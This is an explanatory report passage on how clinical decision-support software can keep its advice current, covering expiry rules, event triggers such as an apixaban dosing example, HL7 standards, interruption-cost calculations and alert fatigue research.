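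Based on their data, Zwietering and colleagues instead propose running the less important rules only on day 4 or 5, or on day 1 and again on day 4 or 5, so that pharmacists get fewer alerts. They admit that the benefit is speculative. A silent rerun takes up nobody's time, so the hospital could get the same reduction and still have the daily data by running every rule daily and showing the less important alerts only on the proposed days.

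### One limit for everything, or one for each case

*AMV-L* (2026) reports that most frameworks for building AI agents delete stored items when they reach a single fixed age, called the time-to-live. This rule is simple, which should help in a hospital too, since a nurse can remember that all dosing advice lapses at midnight. But the limit doesn't depend on what an item contains.

In *A Procedure to Develop Metrics for Currency and Its Application in CRM*, Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier raise a related objection about customer databases. One older method gives each fact a shelf life and lowers its score steadily to zero as it ages. This assumes a maximum lifetime, which many facts, such as a date of birth, do not have. They prefer to treat the score as the probability that the stored value still matches reality. The same caution applies to medical advice, because an expired time limit shows only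 that nobody has checked the advice for a while, not that it is wrong.

The next step up is to set a separate limit for each kind of content. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) built a memory for AI agents in which a language model sorts each new item into one of four classes, from lasting facts to passing details, each with its own rate of decay. They argue that a uniform rate either discards lasting facts too early or keeps short-lived ones too long. When they removed the separate rates, the system's advantage on their test of unfamiliar time intervals fell to less than a fifth of what it had been. But its accuracy at detecting stale items did not suffer, and its gains on other tests shrank with stronger language models. The evidence for separate rates is therefore modest, though the Zuyderland figures also support them.

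A time limit can also vary by item. Google has tested this on Discover, its personalized feed of articles, where a guide to tonight's meteor shower is useless by morning but a health explainer stays useful for months. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han et al., 2026) describes a model that predicts from an article's content how quickly readers will lose interest. Google drops the article once the model predicts that 90% of its eventual readers have already seen it. A separate model drops articles that newer ones have superseded.

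In trials, people rated samples of the articles that each method moved up or down in the feed. With hand-set age cutoffs and a rule for dropping articles whose clicks had collapsed, 4.0% of the articles that moved up were stale, compared with 4.1% of those that moved down, so the cutoffs had no detectable effect. With predicted lifespans, the shares were 7.9% and 11.0%, and using both models widened the gap to 6.9 percentage points. Google had tuned every method not to reduce readers' use of the feed. Stricter cutoffs would have removed more stale articles, but also many good ones.

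Over two years, readers' reports of stale articles fell by 54.9%, with a larger fall for overtaken articles (64.0%) than for those that had only aged (34.4%). There was no comparison group. The lifespan model misses articles that fade slowly, because their predicted readership never reaches 90%. Google had the click histories of a huge number of articles to train it on, whereas the Zuyderland researchers had 428 levetiracetam alerts from a year, so few hospitals could predict a lifespan for each piece of advice in this way.

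Hospitals, however, already vary one time limit with the patient's condition. Nurses in Britain add up points for abnormal vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate, to get the National Early Warning Score. The score determines how soon somebody must measure again. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* describes a hospital where a patient with a score of 0 is due for another check after 12 hours and a patient with a score of 2 after 6 hours. According to *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, nurses using the current version of the system check patients hourly once their score reaches 5 and monitor the sickest continuously.

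Staff can easily follow a time limit because it needs only a number and a chart, but the intervals rest on judgment. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals detect deteriorating patients, concludes that the best frequency of measurement is unclear.

### Distance to the threshold

The early warning score reflects how ill a patient is now. A patient with a mildly abnormal score may be stable or getting worse, and the two cases need different time limits. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, propose a rule that accounts for this difference. They study software that adjusts its own settings as it runs, with a language model approving each adjustment first. If the model needs two seconds to approve an adjustment and the system changes every quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old by the time the adjustment is made.

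Their rule sets the limit as

distance to the safety threshold ÷ recent rate of change.

For example, a patient has a potassium level of 4.9 and is on a drug that is safe only while the level stays below 5.5, which leaves a margin of 0.6. The approval to give the drug lasts 6 hours if the level has been changing by 0.1 per hour, or 2 hours if it has been changing by 0.3 per hour. If the level is already above 5.5, the time limit is zero.

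In the full rule, the rate of change is a running average of the size of past changes, in which the latest change counts for one tenth. A value that has not changed recently would get an infinite time limit, so Shraga and colleagues set a minimum rate of change. They also set a maximum time limit.

The rule would need a few adjustments for patients. The average ignores direction, so a potassium level falling away from 5.5 at 0.3 per hour also gets a limit of only 2 hours. Random measurement error counts as change and shortens the limit. Potassium can be dangerously low as well as high, so the program should calculate a limit for each threshold and use the shorter one. The rule also needs frequent readings, so it suits an intensive care unit better than an ordinary ward with one blood test a day.

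Shraga and colleagues tested the rule in five simulators. They took approvals that were correct when given and counted how many were no longer acceptable eight steps later. They also tested each half of the rule separately.

| Simulator | What the software adjusts | No time check | Full rule | Distance only | Recent change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | A wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
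| SimTune | A model of cloud computing workloads | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| mRUBiS | A self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| SWITCH | The choice of image-recognition model | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SimDex | The assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The share of approvals that expired before use fell from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. It was even lower with distance alone, but this doesn't show that the rate of change adds nothing. These percentages cover only the approvals that a rule lets through, so a rule that blocks nearly everything would also score close to 0%.

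In their only test of usefulness, Shraga and colleagues measured how much blocking adjustments reduced the sensor network's performance under each method. The network's average reward was −960 both with no time check and with the full rule (closer to zero is better). Using distance alone lowered the reward to −1050, apparently because that version blocked many harmless adjustments. A fixed deadline lowered it to −1200.

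The comparison is rather unfair to the fixed deadline because every approval in the test was eight steps old. A deadline could only allow all of them or block all of them, and judging by the reward, it presumably blocked them all. A longer deadline would have had no effect. The test therefore shows how much reward a badly chosen deadline can lose, but a deadline might do better when approvals vary in age.

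The differences between simulators are stronger evidence against a single fixed limit. Shraga and colleagues also checked how often the verdict on a proposed adjustment changed in either direction over eight steps, and found rates from 5.3% in SimDex to 48.4% in DeltaIoT. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, the rate was already close to 48% after one step and hardly rose after that, so shortening a deadline from eight steps to one would have barely lowered it. In mRUBiS, the same change would have cut the rate from 32.7% to 16.5%.

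In the main test, a fixed checking program gave the approvals, so the researchers could study timing without a language model's errors. In a separate check on DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals from four language models were wrong by the time they were used, including some that had been wrong from the start. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a language model's own approvals. The four language models were small or dated. A current one would probably make fewer errors at the start, but its correct approvals would expire just as fast.

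The rule can fail when the potassium changes suddenly. Suppose it has long been changing by 0.1 per hour and then rises by 0.3 in one hour to reach 4.9. The running average increases only to 0.12, so the rule allows 5 hours. But if the potassium keeps rising at the new rate, it will pass 5.5 in 2 hours. Giving more weight to the latest change would help, but an average of past readings can't account for a drug that somebody is about to start. Merimi and colleagues concede that the constant-rate formula has the same weakness, because real facts change in bursts.

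Some advice has no distance to measure. In the urine infection case, a single culture result made reasonable advice wrong. No reading from a patient predicts when experts will revise a guideline, either. These cases need a trigger, with a time limit in case the trigger fails.

Shraga and colleagues include a time limit in what they call a freshness contract. Each approval lists the action, the facts that were checked, when those facts were read, a rule for when the approval expires or needs another check, and a fallback for when either happens. The record for the leg wound has most of this but lacks an expiry time and a fallback. The approval could expire on Friday at 09:00, a day after the wound culture should be back. The patient should then keep taking cephalexin while Dr. Lind, who takes over that morning, reviews the case.

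## Choosing the events that force a new assessment

A trigger prompts staff to reassess old advice when something happens to the patient, whereas a time limit does so on a schedule regardless. The record for the leg wound already has two triggers in its pending cultures, but facts such as the patient's other drugs or a planned operation need triggers too.

### From the basis to a list of triggers

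Building the list means checking each entry in the basis for new values that would change the recommendation if everything else stayed the same. The arrival of any such value is a trigger, and an entry with no such values needs no trigger for now.

Apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots (an anticoagulant), is a good example because its dosing rule is short. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, take it to prevent strokes. On the US label, their usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, reduced to 2.5 mg twice a day for anyone who meets at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

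Suppose a program recommends 5 mg twice a day for a hospital patient who is 82, weighs 63 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2. He meets only the age criterion, so his dose would change if he also met the weight or creatinine criterion.

| Entry in the basis | Trigger | What to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | A result of 1.5 or more | Halve the dose |
| Weight 63 kg | A weight of 60 kg or less | Halve the dose |
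| Age 82 | None | Nothing, since he already meets this criterion for good |
| No drug that weakens apixaban | An order for rifampin, carbamazepine or phenytoin | Avoid the combination |
| No drug that strengthens it | An order for itraconazole or ritonavir | Halve the dose |
| No other anticoagulant | An order for heparin, enoxaparin or warfarin | Stop one of the two, unless this is a planned switch |
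| No bleeding | A note of bleeding, or hemoglobin down by 2 g/dL | Whether to stop apixaban, within the hour |
| No operation planned | A booking for surgery or a spinal injection | When to stop beforehand, often 48 hours |
| Pending: heart ultrasound | A report of a badly narrowed mitral valve | Change to warfarin |
| Patient on the medical ward | Transfer or discharge | Whether the new orders include apixaban exactly once |
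| Treatment not yet started | The first dose | Close the advice to start, and keep watching the dose |

A hospital's pharmacists would add other triggers to this list, such as liver disease. Several of the triggers already listed have nothing to do with the patient's health. A transfer matters because staff often rewrite the orders and may drop the drug or enter it twice. An order for heparin matters because a second doctor may have acted without seeing the first recommendation.

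The same drug can need different triggers in different patients. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 85 kg, a creatinine of 1.5 would meet only one criterion for reducing his apixaban dose, so the dose would stay the same. A hospital that reviewed every apixaban prescription at that level would review his unnecessarily.

The list of triggers also goes out of date. If the 82-year-old's creatinine reaches 1.6 and his doctor halves the dose, a later fall below 1.5 becomes a trigger and weight loss stops being one. If he starts ritonavir, stopping it becomes a trigger. The program should therefore rebuild the list at every re-evaluation. It may also need a lower creatinine limit for restoring the full dose, say 1.3, because otherwise a creatinine that hovers around 1.5 would change his dose every few days.

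More seriously, asking about one entry at a time misses changes that matter only in combination. Take a woman of 76 who weighs 66 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3. She meets none of the criteria for the lower dose, so no single change would alter her dose, and her list contains no trigger for weight or creatinine. If her creatinine then rises to 1.6 and she later loses 7 kg, she needs the lower dose, but nothing will have triggered a new assessment. Rerunning the program silently whenever any entry it uses changes, even if that change alone shouldn't matter, would catch this. With a fixed dosing rule, each rerun takes almost no computation.

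Facts can also change while the program is still working. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) addresses this problem for software that plans sequences of actions. An AI agent that spends ten minutes on a chart could miss a result that arrives in the fifth minute, so it should start listening for triggers before it reads the chart.

### Truth maintenance and plan monitoring

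Researchers worked on this problem long before hospitals had AI advice. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores every conclusion with the reasons for it. Each reason lists the beliefs that must be present and those that must be absent. If both conditions are met, the program accepts the conclusion and labels it "in". When a belief changes, the program follows the recorded links and relabels everything that depended on it.

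For the apixaban patient, the first list would contain atrial fibrillation and the second would contain active bleeding. Recording a bleed invalidates the reason, and the conclusion goes "out". The program keeps the invalid reason, so the conclusion returns automatically once the bleeding entry is removed. This is logically sound but medically risky, because a doctor should decide when to restart an anticoagulant after a bleed.

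A conclusion can have several reasons, and it remains valid as long as one of them holds. Suppose the patient also has a blood clot in his leg. If a cardiologist withdraws the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, the patient still needs an anticoagulant, and a trigger that withdrew the advice along with the diagnosis would harm him. The dose is a separate conclusion with its own reasons, so someone would have to reassess it.

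Philosophers call this a foundations approach to belief, because a belief is kept only while the reasons for it hold. On the rival coherence approach, a belief can stay as long as it fits with the others, whatever first supported it. Prescriptions show why the reasons are worth keeping. A doctor may start a patient on apixaban for a suspected clot in the lung that a scan later rules out. Nothing else in the chart contradicts the prescription, so a consistency check would not catch it, and the patient could go on taking a drug he has no reason to take.

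Advice can also stop being the best choice even when everything in its favor is still true. Suppose the program had recommended warfarin, an older anticoagulant, because the patient's insurance did not cover apixaban. If the coverage changes, warfarin is still as safe and effective for him, but apixaban may now be better. A truth maintenance system would detect this only if somebody had listed "apixaban is covered" among the beliefs that must be absent for the recommendation to stand.

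In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) study planners, programs that search for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. Since the early 1970s, planners had been able to store the conditions under which a plan would still work. Fritz and McIlraith's method also stores the conditions under which the plan would still be the best one. They were partly motivated by robot football, where the robots observe the field about ten times a second and cannot make a new plan each time.

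Their example is a buyer who has to choose between two markets. With invented numbers, the round trip to the first costs 10 and each item there costs 3, while the trip to the second costs 20 and each item costs 2. For r items the totals are

10 + 3r and 20 + 2r,

so the first market is cheaper up to 10 items. If the buyer sets out for 6 items and the order grows to 8, the plan stands. If it grows to 12, the second market wins, 44 to 46. The planner works this out by carrying the cost of each alternative back to the present, which leaves a formula that mentions only the facts that bear on the choice. It can ignore a new price at a market that its search never had to consider, for instance because the drive alone costs too much.

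In one set of tests, Fritz and McIlraith changed one fact at a time across 2,574 cases, for example by raising or lowering a number by up to half. Their monitor kept the existing plan without a new search in 1,785 cases. In 105 cases the plan no longer worked, and in the other 684 the monitor triggered a new search. The old plan was still the best in 340 of those 684 cases.

The monitor therefore raised 789 alarms for 449 changes that mattered. Fritz and McIlraith prove that it misses no such change, but the other 340 alarms led to needless searches. The monitor was also about 209 times faster on average than planning from scratch, mainly because it rechecked only conditions that mentioned a changed fact.

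Hospitals in 2004 would have needed more than ten notices for each late result that potentially called for action, but the comparison favors the planner, which had a complete model of its small world and an exact cost for every alternative. An apixaban program can come close to this for the dose, because the dosing rule is exact. Nobody has a cost formula for the choice between apixaban and warfarin, and the proof doesn't cover facts the model leaves out.

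### The case for events over clocks

Control engineers have calculated how much re-evaluating on a trigger can improve on a fixed schedule. Let x be the difference between a patient's current value, such as his potassium, and the value on which the advice rests. Each re-evaluation resets x to zero. Between re-evaluations, x changes randomly, up or down with equal chance, and is scaled so that the average of x² grows by 1 per unit of time.

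With a re-evaluation every h units of time, the average of x² is t when the advice has reached age t. Over the whole interval this gives a mean squared error of

(1/h) × ∫ t dt from 0 to h = h/2.

Now let the re-evaluation happen when x reaches a threshold, d or −d. The average of x² grows by 1 per unit of time and x² equals d² at the moment of the reset, so the average wait is d². For a fair comparison, both methods should re-evaluate equally often, which means d² = h. Under the threshold rule x spends most of its time near zero, and its probability density falls in a straight line to nothing at the thresholds:

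f(x) = (d − |x|) ÷ d².

The mean squared error is then

∫ x² f(x) dx from −d to d = d²/6 = h/6.

For the same number of re-evaluations, re-evaluating when a threshold is crossed leaves a third of the error left by re-evaluating on a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule would need three times as many re-evaluations to match it. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) derive both results in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*. They also give a larger factor of 4.7, but it compares an instant reset at the threshold with a more gradual correction on the schedule, while the factor of 3 uses the same reset for both.

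Suppose a patient's potassium typically drifts by 0.4 mmol/L in a day. Re-evaluating daily leaves a typical error of 0.28 mmol/L, while re-evaluating whenever the potassium has drifted by 0.4 takes the same effort on average and leaves 0.16. A daily schedule wastes checks when the potassium has hardly moved and catches fast changes too late. The threshold also caps the error at 0.4, whereas the error under a daily schedule has no upper limit.

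In real patients, potassium does not drift freely because the kidneys correct it. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems*, find that event-based sampling has a larger advantage over sampling at fixed intervals when deviations reinforce themselves, especially if the intervals are long. Event triggers should therefore help most in patients whose kidneys are failing. However, Åström and Bernhardsson claim better performance only for "some simple systems", and a patient is more complex than those.

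### Tests that nobody orders

The factor of 3 assumes that someone observes x continuously and that observing it uses no resources. Åström and Bernhardsson also consider frequent rather than continuous observation, and find that little is lost as long as the observations come much more often than the resets.

A bedside heart monitor meets that condition, but a daily blood test does not. If measurements are a units of time apart, the average of x² grows to at least a before the next one, so the mean squared error cannot fall below a/2. Re-evaluating the advice after every test achieves a/2. With one potassium test a day, no threshold can therefore be more accurate than daily re-evaluation, but using a threshold can still save work by skipping re-evaluation on days when the potassium barely changed.

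How well a trigger works therefore depends on how the fact gets into the record. Staff enter drug orders, transfers and bookings through the hospital's own software, so the program can detect them at once without extra work. Laboratory values appear only when somebody orders a test. Once the patient is at home, the hospital may never learn that he has started taking aspirin from a supermarket or that his gums bleed.

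The gaps are also uneven across patients. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, so triggers fire most readily for people staff are already watching. A man who misses his appointments produces no events, so the software treats him the same as a man whose kidneys are stable.

Someone therefore has to decide when a check is worth making. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats this as a separate decision problem. The value of a check depends on how likely its result is to change the plan and on how well the best available plan would do without the check. To calculate that value, the planner needs the probability that each condition fails, the harm from acting after it has failed, the value of the best alternative, and a model of how the checks work.

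In its simplest form, let q be the probability that the creatinine has crossed the limit, L the harm of staying on the wrong dose until the next opportunity to check, and c the cost of the test. The test is worth ordering when

qL > c.

If the harm from an error, L, is 50 times the cost of the test, the test is worth doing once the chance of that error, q, passes 2%. Without a new measurement, q generally grows with time, so this rule amounts to a time limit. Hospitals rarely know q or L well, but even rough guesses show that a cheap test that guards against a serious error should be repeated often.

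The apixaban patient needs such a limit when he goes home. For patients whose creatinine clearance is 60 mL/min or less, a rule of thumb from European cardiologists is to divide the clearance by 10 to get the number of months between kidney tests. His clearance is about 42 mL/min by the usual formula, so his limit is roughly four months. The clock should restart when a nurse takes a new blood sample, not when someone clicks on a reminder.

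If four months pass without a sample, the software should request a test and leave the prescription unchanged until the result arrives, because stopping apixaban abruptly raises the risk of a stroke. The time limit is also a backup for triggers that fail for technical reasons, like the misdirected cancer test alerts at the Houston veterans' hospital.

### What health record software can detect

HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, has three that are relevant here. The oldest, Arden Syntax, dates from around 1990 and lets hospitals write medical rules as small separate programs. Each program's "evoke" slot lists the events that start it, such as the storage of a new potassium result, and can also contain a delay or a repeating schedule. A single rule can therefore start when a doctor orders apixaban, wait four months and check whether a creatinine result has come in. Each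 hospital's own software then determines what happens to the rule's message.

HL7's *CDS Hooks* connects a health record to outside advice services. A "hook" is a step in the user's work, such as opening a patient's chart or signing an order. When the user reaches that step, the health record software sends the service a request, and the service should reply within about half a second with "cards", short pieces of advice shown on the screen. Because hooks respond to what a clinician does, a creatinine result that arrives at 3 a.m. triggers no request until somebody opens the chart, unless the hospital and its vendor have defined their own hook.

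HL7 lists decisions based on outdated patient data among the safety risks of the standard, but a card has no field for an expiry time. The access token that lets a service read the patient's record does expire, after 300 seconds in HL7's example. Once the service has returned a card, its only further contact with the health record software about that card is optional feedback on whether the user accepted the advice.

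A service can replace its advice when another hook calls it, and HL7 recommends that the software then remove the service's earlier cards. If it does, a reply with no cards withdraws the earlier advice. But the service can't send that reply until the next hook, which may come hours later or never. Because HL7 doesn't require software to remove old cards, clinicians could also see different things on different systems. Van den Heuvel (2019), in *CDS Hooks dynamics*, described some systems that replaced cards when an order changed and others that left all of them in place. That same month, Varghese (2019), in *CDS Hooks feature request*, asked for a way to refresh individual cards.

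HL7's *CDSHooks Response* lists all the card fields for the next version, 3.0.0, and again none is for expiry or withdrawal. That version is still a working build that changes regularly, and HL7 lists 2.0.1 as the current published version. Both versions allow custom fields, so a hospital and a vendor could agree to use one for an expiry time, but other systems would ignore it.

The third standard, FHIR Subscriptions, comes closest to a real trigger. FHIR is HL7's common format for health records, in which every test result, prescription or hospital stay is a separate item. A "topic" defines an event, and a program that subscribes to the topic gets a notification when the event occurs. The Argonaut Project's *Subscriptions R5 Backport* gives the example of a hospital stay whose status changes to "in progress", with a filter for one patient. HL7 allows a topic's event to be the creation, change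 or deletion of an item, and the topic's definition can include a comparison with the item's previous state.

Comparing an item's previous and current states works for transfers and stopped prescriptions, where one item changes. It doesn't work for a creatinine rise from 1.2 to 1.6, because each blood test normally creates a new item with no previous state. The topic can report every new creatinine result, but the advice program must then compare it with the stored basis for its recommendation.

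Subscribers often can't define the events they need. According to HL7's *Subscriptions R5 Backport*, programs using FHIR R4, an older version of the format, mostly have to choose from predefined topics. Health Samurai, a software vendor, adds that official topics often describe an event only by a code, which a person must interpret and turn into a working rule.

A subscription can also fail without the subscriber noticing. The standard therefore includes a "heartbeat", a notification that the server sends at a set interval even if nothing has happened, so that the subscriber can tell a lack of new events from a broken connection. The server may change the interval that the subscriber asked for, and HL7 requires the subscriber to check which interval was set. A subscription can also have an end date, when it is deleted even if the advice is still valid. Any remaining triggers then stop working.

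When a subscription reports the 3 a.m. creatinine result, the program can rerun the apixaban rule and find that the dose should be halved. However, CDS Hooks gives it no way to correct the card already on the screen. The program could instead store its advice as a FHIR "Task", a record of work that somebody should do, with a period for completion and a status that can be set to "cancelled". It could then cancel the old task overnight and create a new one with the lower dose. This would help only if the hospital's software shows such tasks to prescribers.

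## Deciding whether to interrupt someone

Software can reassess its advice constantly and still send few messages. The apixaban patient's 3 a.m. creatinine result, for example, is not in itself a reason to wake a doctor. If his next tablet is due at 8 a.m., the delay cannot harm him before then, so someone only needs to change the order before he takes it.

DIHI, a health innovation institute at Duke University, describes a tool that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of deterioration every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is above a threshold. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, although it recalculates the risk 18 times in that period.

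Suppose a hospital ward has 200 live recommendations, and the facts behind each one change 10 times a day. Sending staff a notice for every change would mean 2,000 notices a day, or one every 43 seconds. If only 5% of the changes alter the advice, sending notices only for those cuts the total to 100 a day. The software can usually replace an altered recommendation without telling anyone if nobody has acted on it yet. If that is true of half of them, 50 notices a day remain.

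The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. At 20%, the ward would still get 200 notices a day. A hospital can measure its own figure by silently rerunning recommendations for a few weeks. Even at 5%, the ward would get 50 notices a day, about one every half hour around the clock, and many of them can wait.

### Five ways to handle a change

The right way to handle the new creatinine result depends on what has already happened to the old advice.

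| What the software does | When this suits the apixaban patient | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the old advice silently | Nobody has opened the advice to give 5 mg | A doctor may have heard about it from a colleague |
| Changes its status on the screen | A doctor has read the advice but not yet prescribed | The doctor may prescribe from memory without looking again |
| Adds the change to a list that goes out at set times | He already takes 5 mg, and a pharmacist will read the list before his next dose | The list may go unread or arrive after the dose |
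| Sends a message to another team | He already takes 5 mg, his own doctor is off duty and a night pharmacist can deal with the order | The other team may not know why he takes the drug |
| Interrupts his doctor | He takes 5 mg and has started to bleed | The doctor may be in the middle of something more urgent |

Removing advice without notifying anyone is safe only if the software can detect whether someone has acted on it. The software can check for a prescription or a recorded dose, but a doctor who read the advice on the morning round may be planning to write the order after lunch. Once someone has opened the advice, it is therefore safer to change its status visibly than to remove it.

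Advice to avoid something is harder to track. If a program recommends against giving a patient ibuprofen and the doctor agrees, the record shows no ibuprofen, as it would if nobody had read the advice. The software should treat such advice as acted on as soon as someone opens it.

Once a patient has started a drug, removing the advice from the screen doesn't stop the doses. Someone has to be told that the advice has changed, and the message should include what the patient has already received. For the apixaban patient, it would give the time of his last 5 mg dose, the new creatinine level and the time by which someone needs to change the order.

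### When an interruption is worth its cost

Researchers at Microsoft worked out a rule for this decision while studying email. In a paper that first appeared in 1999, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, compared the cost of interrupting a computer user with the cost of leaving a message until the user next checks the inbox. In simplified form, the software should interrupt if

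p × H × T > C,

where p is the chance that the change matters, H is the harm per hour of delay if it does, T is the number of hours until the person would look anyway, and C is the cost of the interruption.

Both sides need the same unit. A hospital could use minutes of staff time, so that H is the number of minutes it would spend to avoid an hour's delay. C depends on what the person is doing, which the software may not know, so Horvitz and colleagues average over the possibilities. Suppose a doctor is at a desk 90% of the time, where an interruption costs 2 minutes, and performing a procedure 10% of the time, where it costs 32. Then

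C = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 minutes.

With that cost, and with invented values for everything else, the rule gives these results:

| Change | p | H | T | p × H × T | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium reaches 6.3 in a patient taking a drug that raises it | 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 240 | Interrupt |
| A culture shows that the patient's antibiotic will not work | 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 72 | Interrupt |
| Recovering kidneys make an antibiotic dose slightly too low | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Wait |
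| The same, on Friday evening with no review until Monday | 0.5 | 2 | 60 | 60 | Interrupt |
| An equally good drug becomes available more cheaply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 24 | 2.2 | Wait |

The two kidney rows differ only in when someone would next check. An alert system that ranks changes by medical severity alone would treat them the same, so it would either interrupt someone needlessly on a weekday or leave the patient underdosed all weekend.

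The software can also wait for a better moment. Suppose it has information that the doctor is in a procedure that will end in 20 minutes, and interrupting now would lose 32 minutes. For the culture result, waiting causes 0.9 × 20 ÷ 3 = 6 minutes of harm, plus the usual 2 minutes lost to an interruption at the desk, so waiting is better. For the potassium result, waiting causes 16 minutes of harm plus the same 2 for the interruption. That is still less than 32, but messaging a second doctor who is free loses only 2 minutes, so the software should send the result to that doctor.

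Horvitz and colleagues estimated what people were doing from their calendars, their use of the keyboard and mouse, and the sound in their offices. A hospital could use the operating room schedule or the times of drug rounds instead.

#### Combining messages

Several small changes can together justify an interruption even if none does alone. Horvitz and colleagues add up the values of the messages and subtract the disruption caused by a single, longer interruption. Suppose five changes are each worth 3 minutes, and a combined message takes 5 minutes plus 1 for each item after the first. The combined message is worth 15 minutes and takes 9. The sum overstates the value when the messages concern the same thing. If one creatinine result alters the doses of four drugs, the doctor needs one message about the kidneys that lists the four doses.

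A list that people reliably read also reduces the need to interrupt them, because it shortens T. If a pharmacist reads a list every four hours, no change waits longer than that, so an interruption is worthwhile only if

p × H > 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 minutes per hour.

For the kidney change, p × H is 1, so this ward would always put the change on the list, even on a Friday evening. Horvitz and colleagues used theory to derive the rule for combining messages and did not test it on users.

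#### Where the rule falls short

The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, but for many drugs the harm comes with the next dose. The apixaban patient comes to no harm until 8 a.m., when he takes twice the dose he needs. In such cases, the software should check whether anyone will look before the next dose and, if not, send a message in time. Horvitz and colleagues note that a message about a meeting loses most of its value once the meeting has begun, but they use constant rates to keep the calculation simple.

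It also counts the full benefit of an alert even if nobody responds. The email trials at Brigham and Women's Hospital showed that doctors can learn of a result without acting on it. If an alert would lead to action in only 40% of cases, the software should multiply the left side by 0.4.

The evidence for the method is limited. Horvitz and colleagues trained a program to estimate how urgent each email was, and one of the researchers scored 200 of his own messages by hand. The program's estimates agreed closely with his scores (a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using the program to rank one person's email, but doesn't show that anyone worked better with the rule. Hospitals would also have to guess p and H, though the benefit of interrupting for the potassium result is 48 times the disruption, so the guesses could be well off without changing the decision.

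### How people respond to repeated alerts

So far C has covered only the time lost to one interruption. Alert fatigue adds a further cost, which could be larger.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used records from January 2010 to June 2013 to measure how often 112 primary care clinicians accepted software alerts at a network of health centers in and around New York City. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

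For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, their acceptance rate was 30% lower (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Reminder acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The median share of repeats per clinician was 26.2% for reminders and 31.8% for drug warnings (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures). The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference to acceptance.

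If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, adding reminders soon reduces the total number accepted. The typical clinician got about three per visit. At three, the implied acceptance rate is about 21%, or 0.62 accepted reminders per visit. A fourth would lower the rate to about 15%. On average, clinicians would accept 0.15 of the new reminder but 0.19 fewer of the other three, so the total would fall. Given the confidence interval, the number of reminders that maximizes acceptances could be anywhere from two to five.

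But ignoring reminders may also cause clinicians to receive more of them, and more repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder to vaccinate a patient, the patient remains unvaccinated and the reminder comes back at the next visit. This would happen even if alert fatigue did not exist. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders rather than fewer, which suggests that hidden differences between clinicians or their patients affected the figures. The true effect of an extra reminder is probably smaller than 30%.

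Data on individual repeats are more useful for deciding what to silence. If a clinician had dismissed a reminder the first time, 87.9% of its repeats were also dismissed. For drug warnings the figure was 99.9%, so repeating a dismissed warning changed the clinician's response about once in a thousand times. Repeating the same warning on the same facts therefore interrupts the clinician for almost no benefit. If a new laboratory value has made the drug interaction more dangerous, the software should show that value instead of repeating the old text.

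Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that clinicians respond less to an alert just because it is old. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of the six new reminders they followed. That reminder was for flu vaccine, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, other research they cite found that clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Reducing the number of alerts therefore seems safer than redesigning them every few months, though a hospital should watch for both excessive alerts and declining responses to old ones.

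Excess alerts can also lead to mistakes. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which experts looked for drug interaction warnings that clinicians had wrongly dismissed. The only factor linked to these errors was the number of less important alerts on the screen at the same time. In a simulation, doctors working under time pressure mishandled some alerts without conscious thought. A randomized trial of public health messages to clinicians found that each extra message per week lowered their odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

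This evidence covers only mistakes in handling alerts. C should also include mistakes in the work that an alert interrupts, such as a nurse losing her place while measuring out a drug. These studies give no rate for those mistakes. If a hospital sets C at two minutes because an alert takes two minutes to read, that value is almost certainly too low.

### Silencing windows

A patient whose risk stays high could set off an alarm every time the software recalculates that risk. Many systems therefore use a silencing window, a period after an alert when the system does not repeat it.

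*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) tests a 30-minute silence after each alarm, using past records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Every five minutes, the system estimates whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. If a patient's risk stays above the alarm threshold for four hours, staff would get 8 alarms instead of 48.

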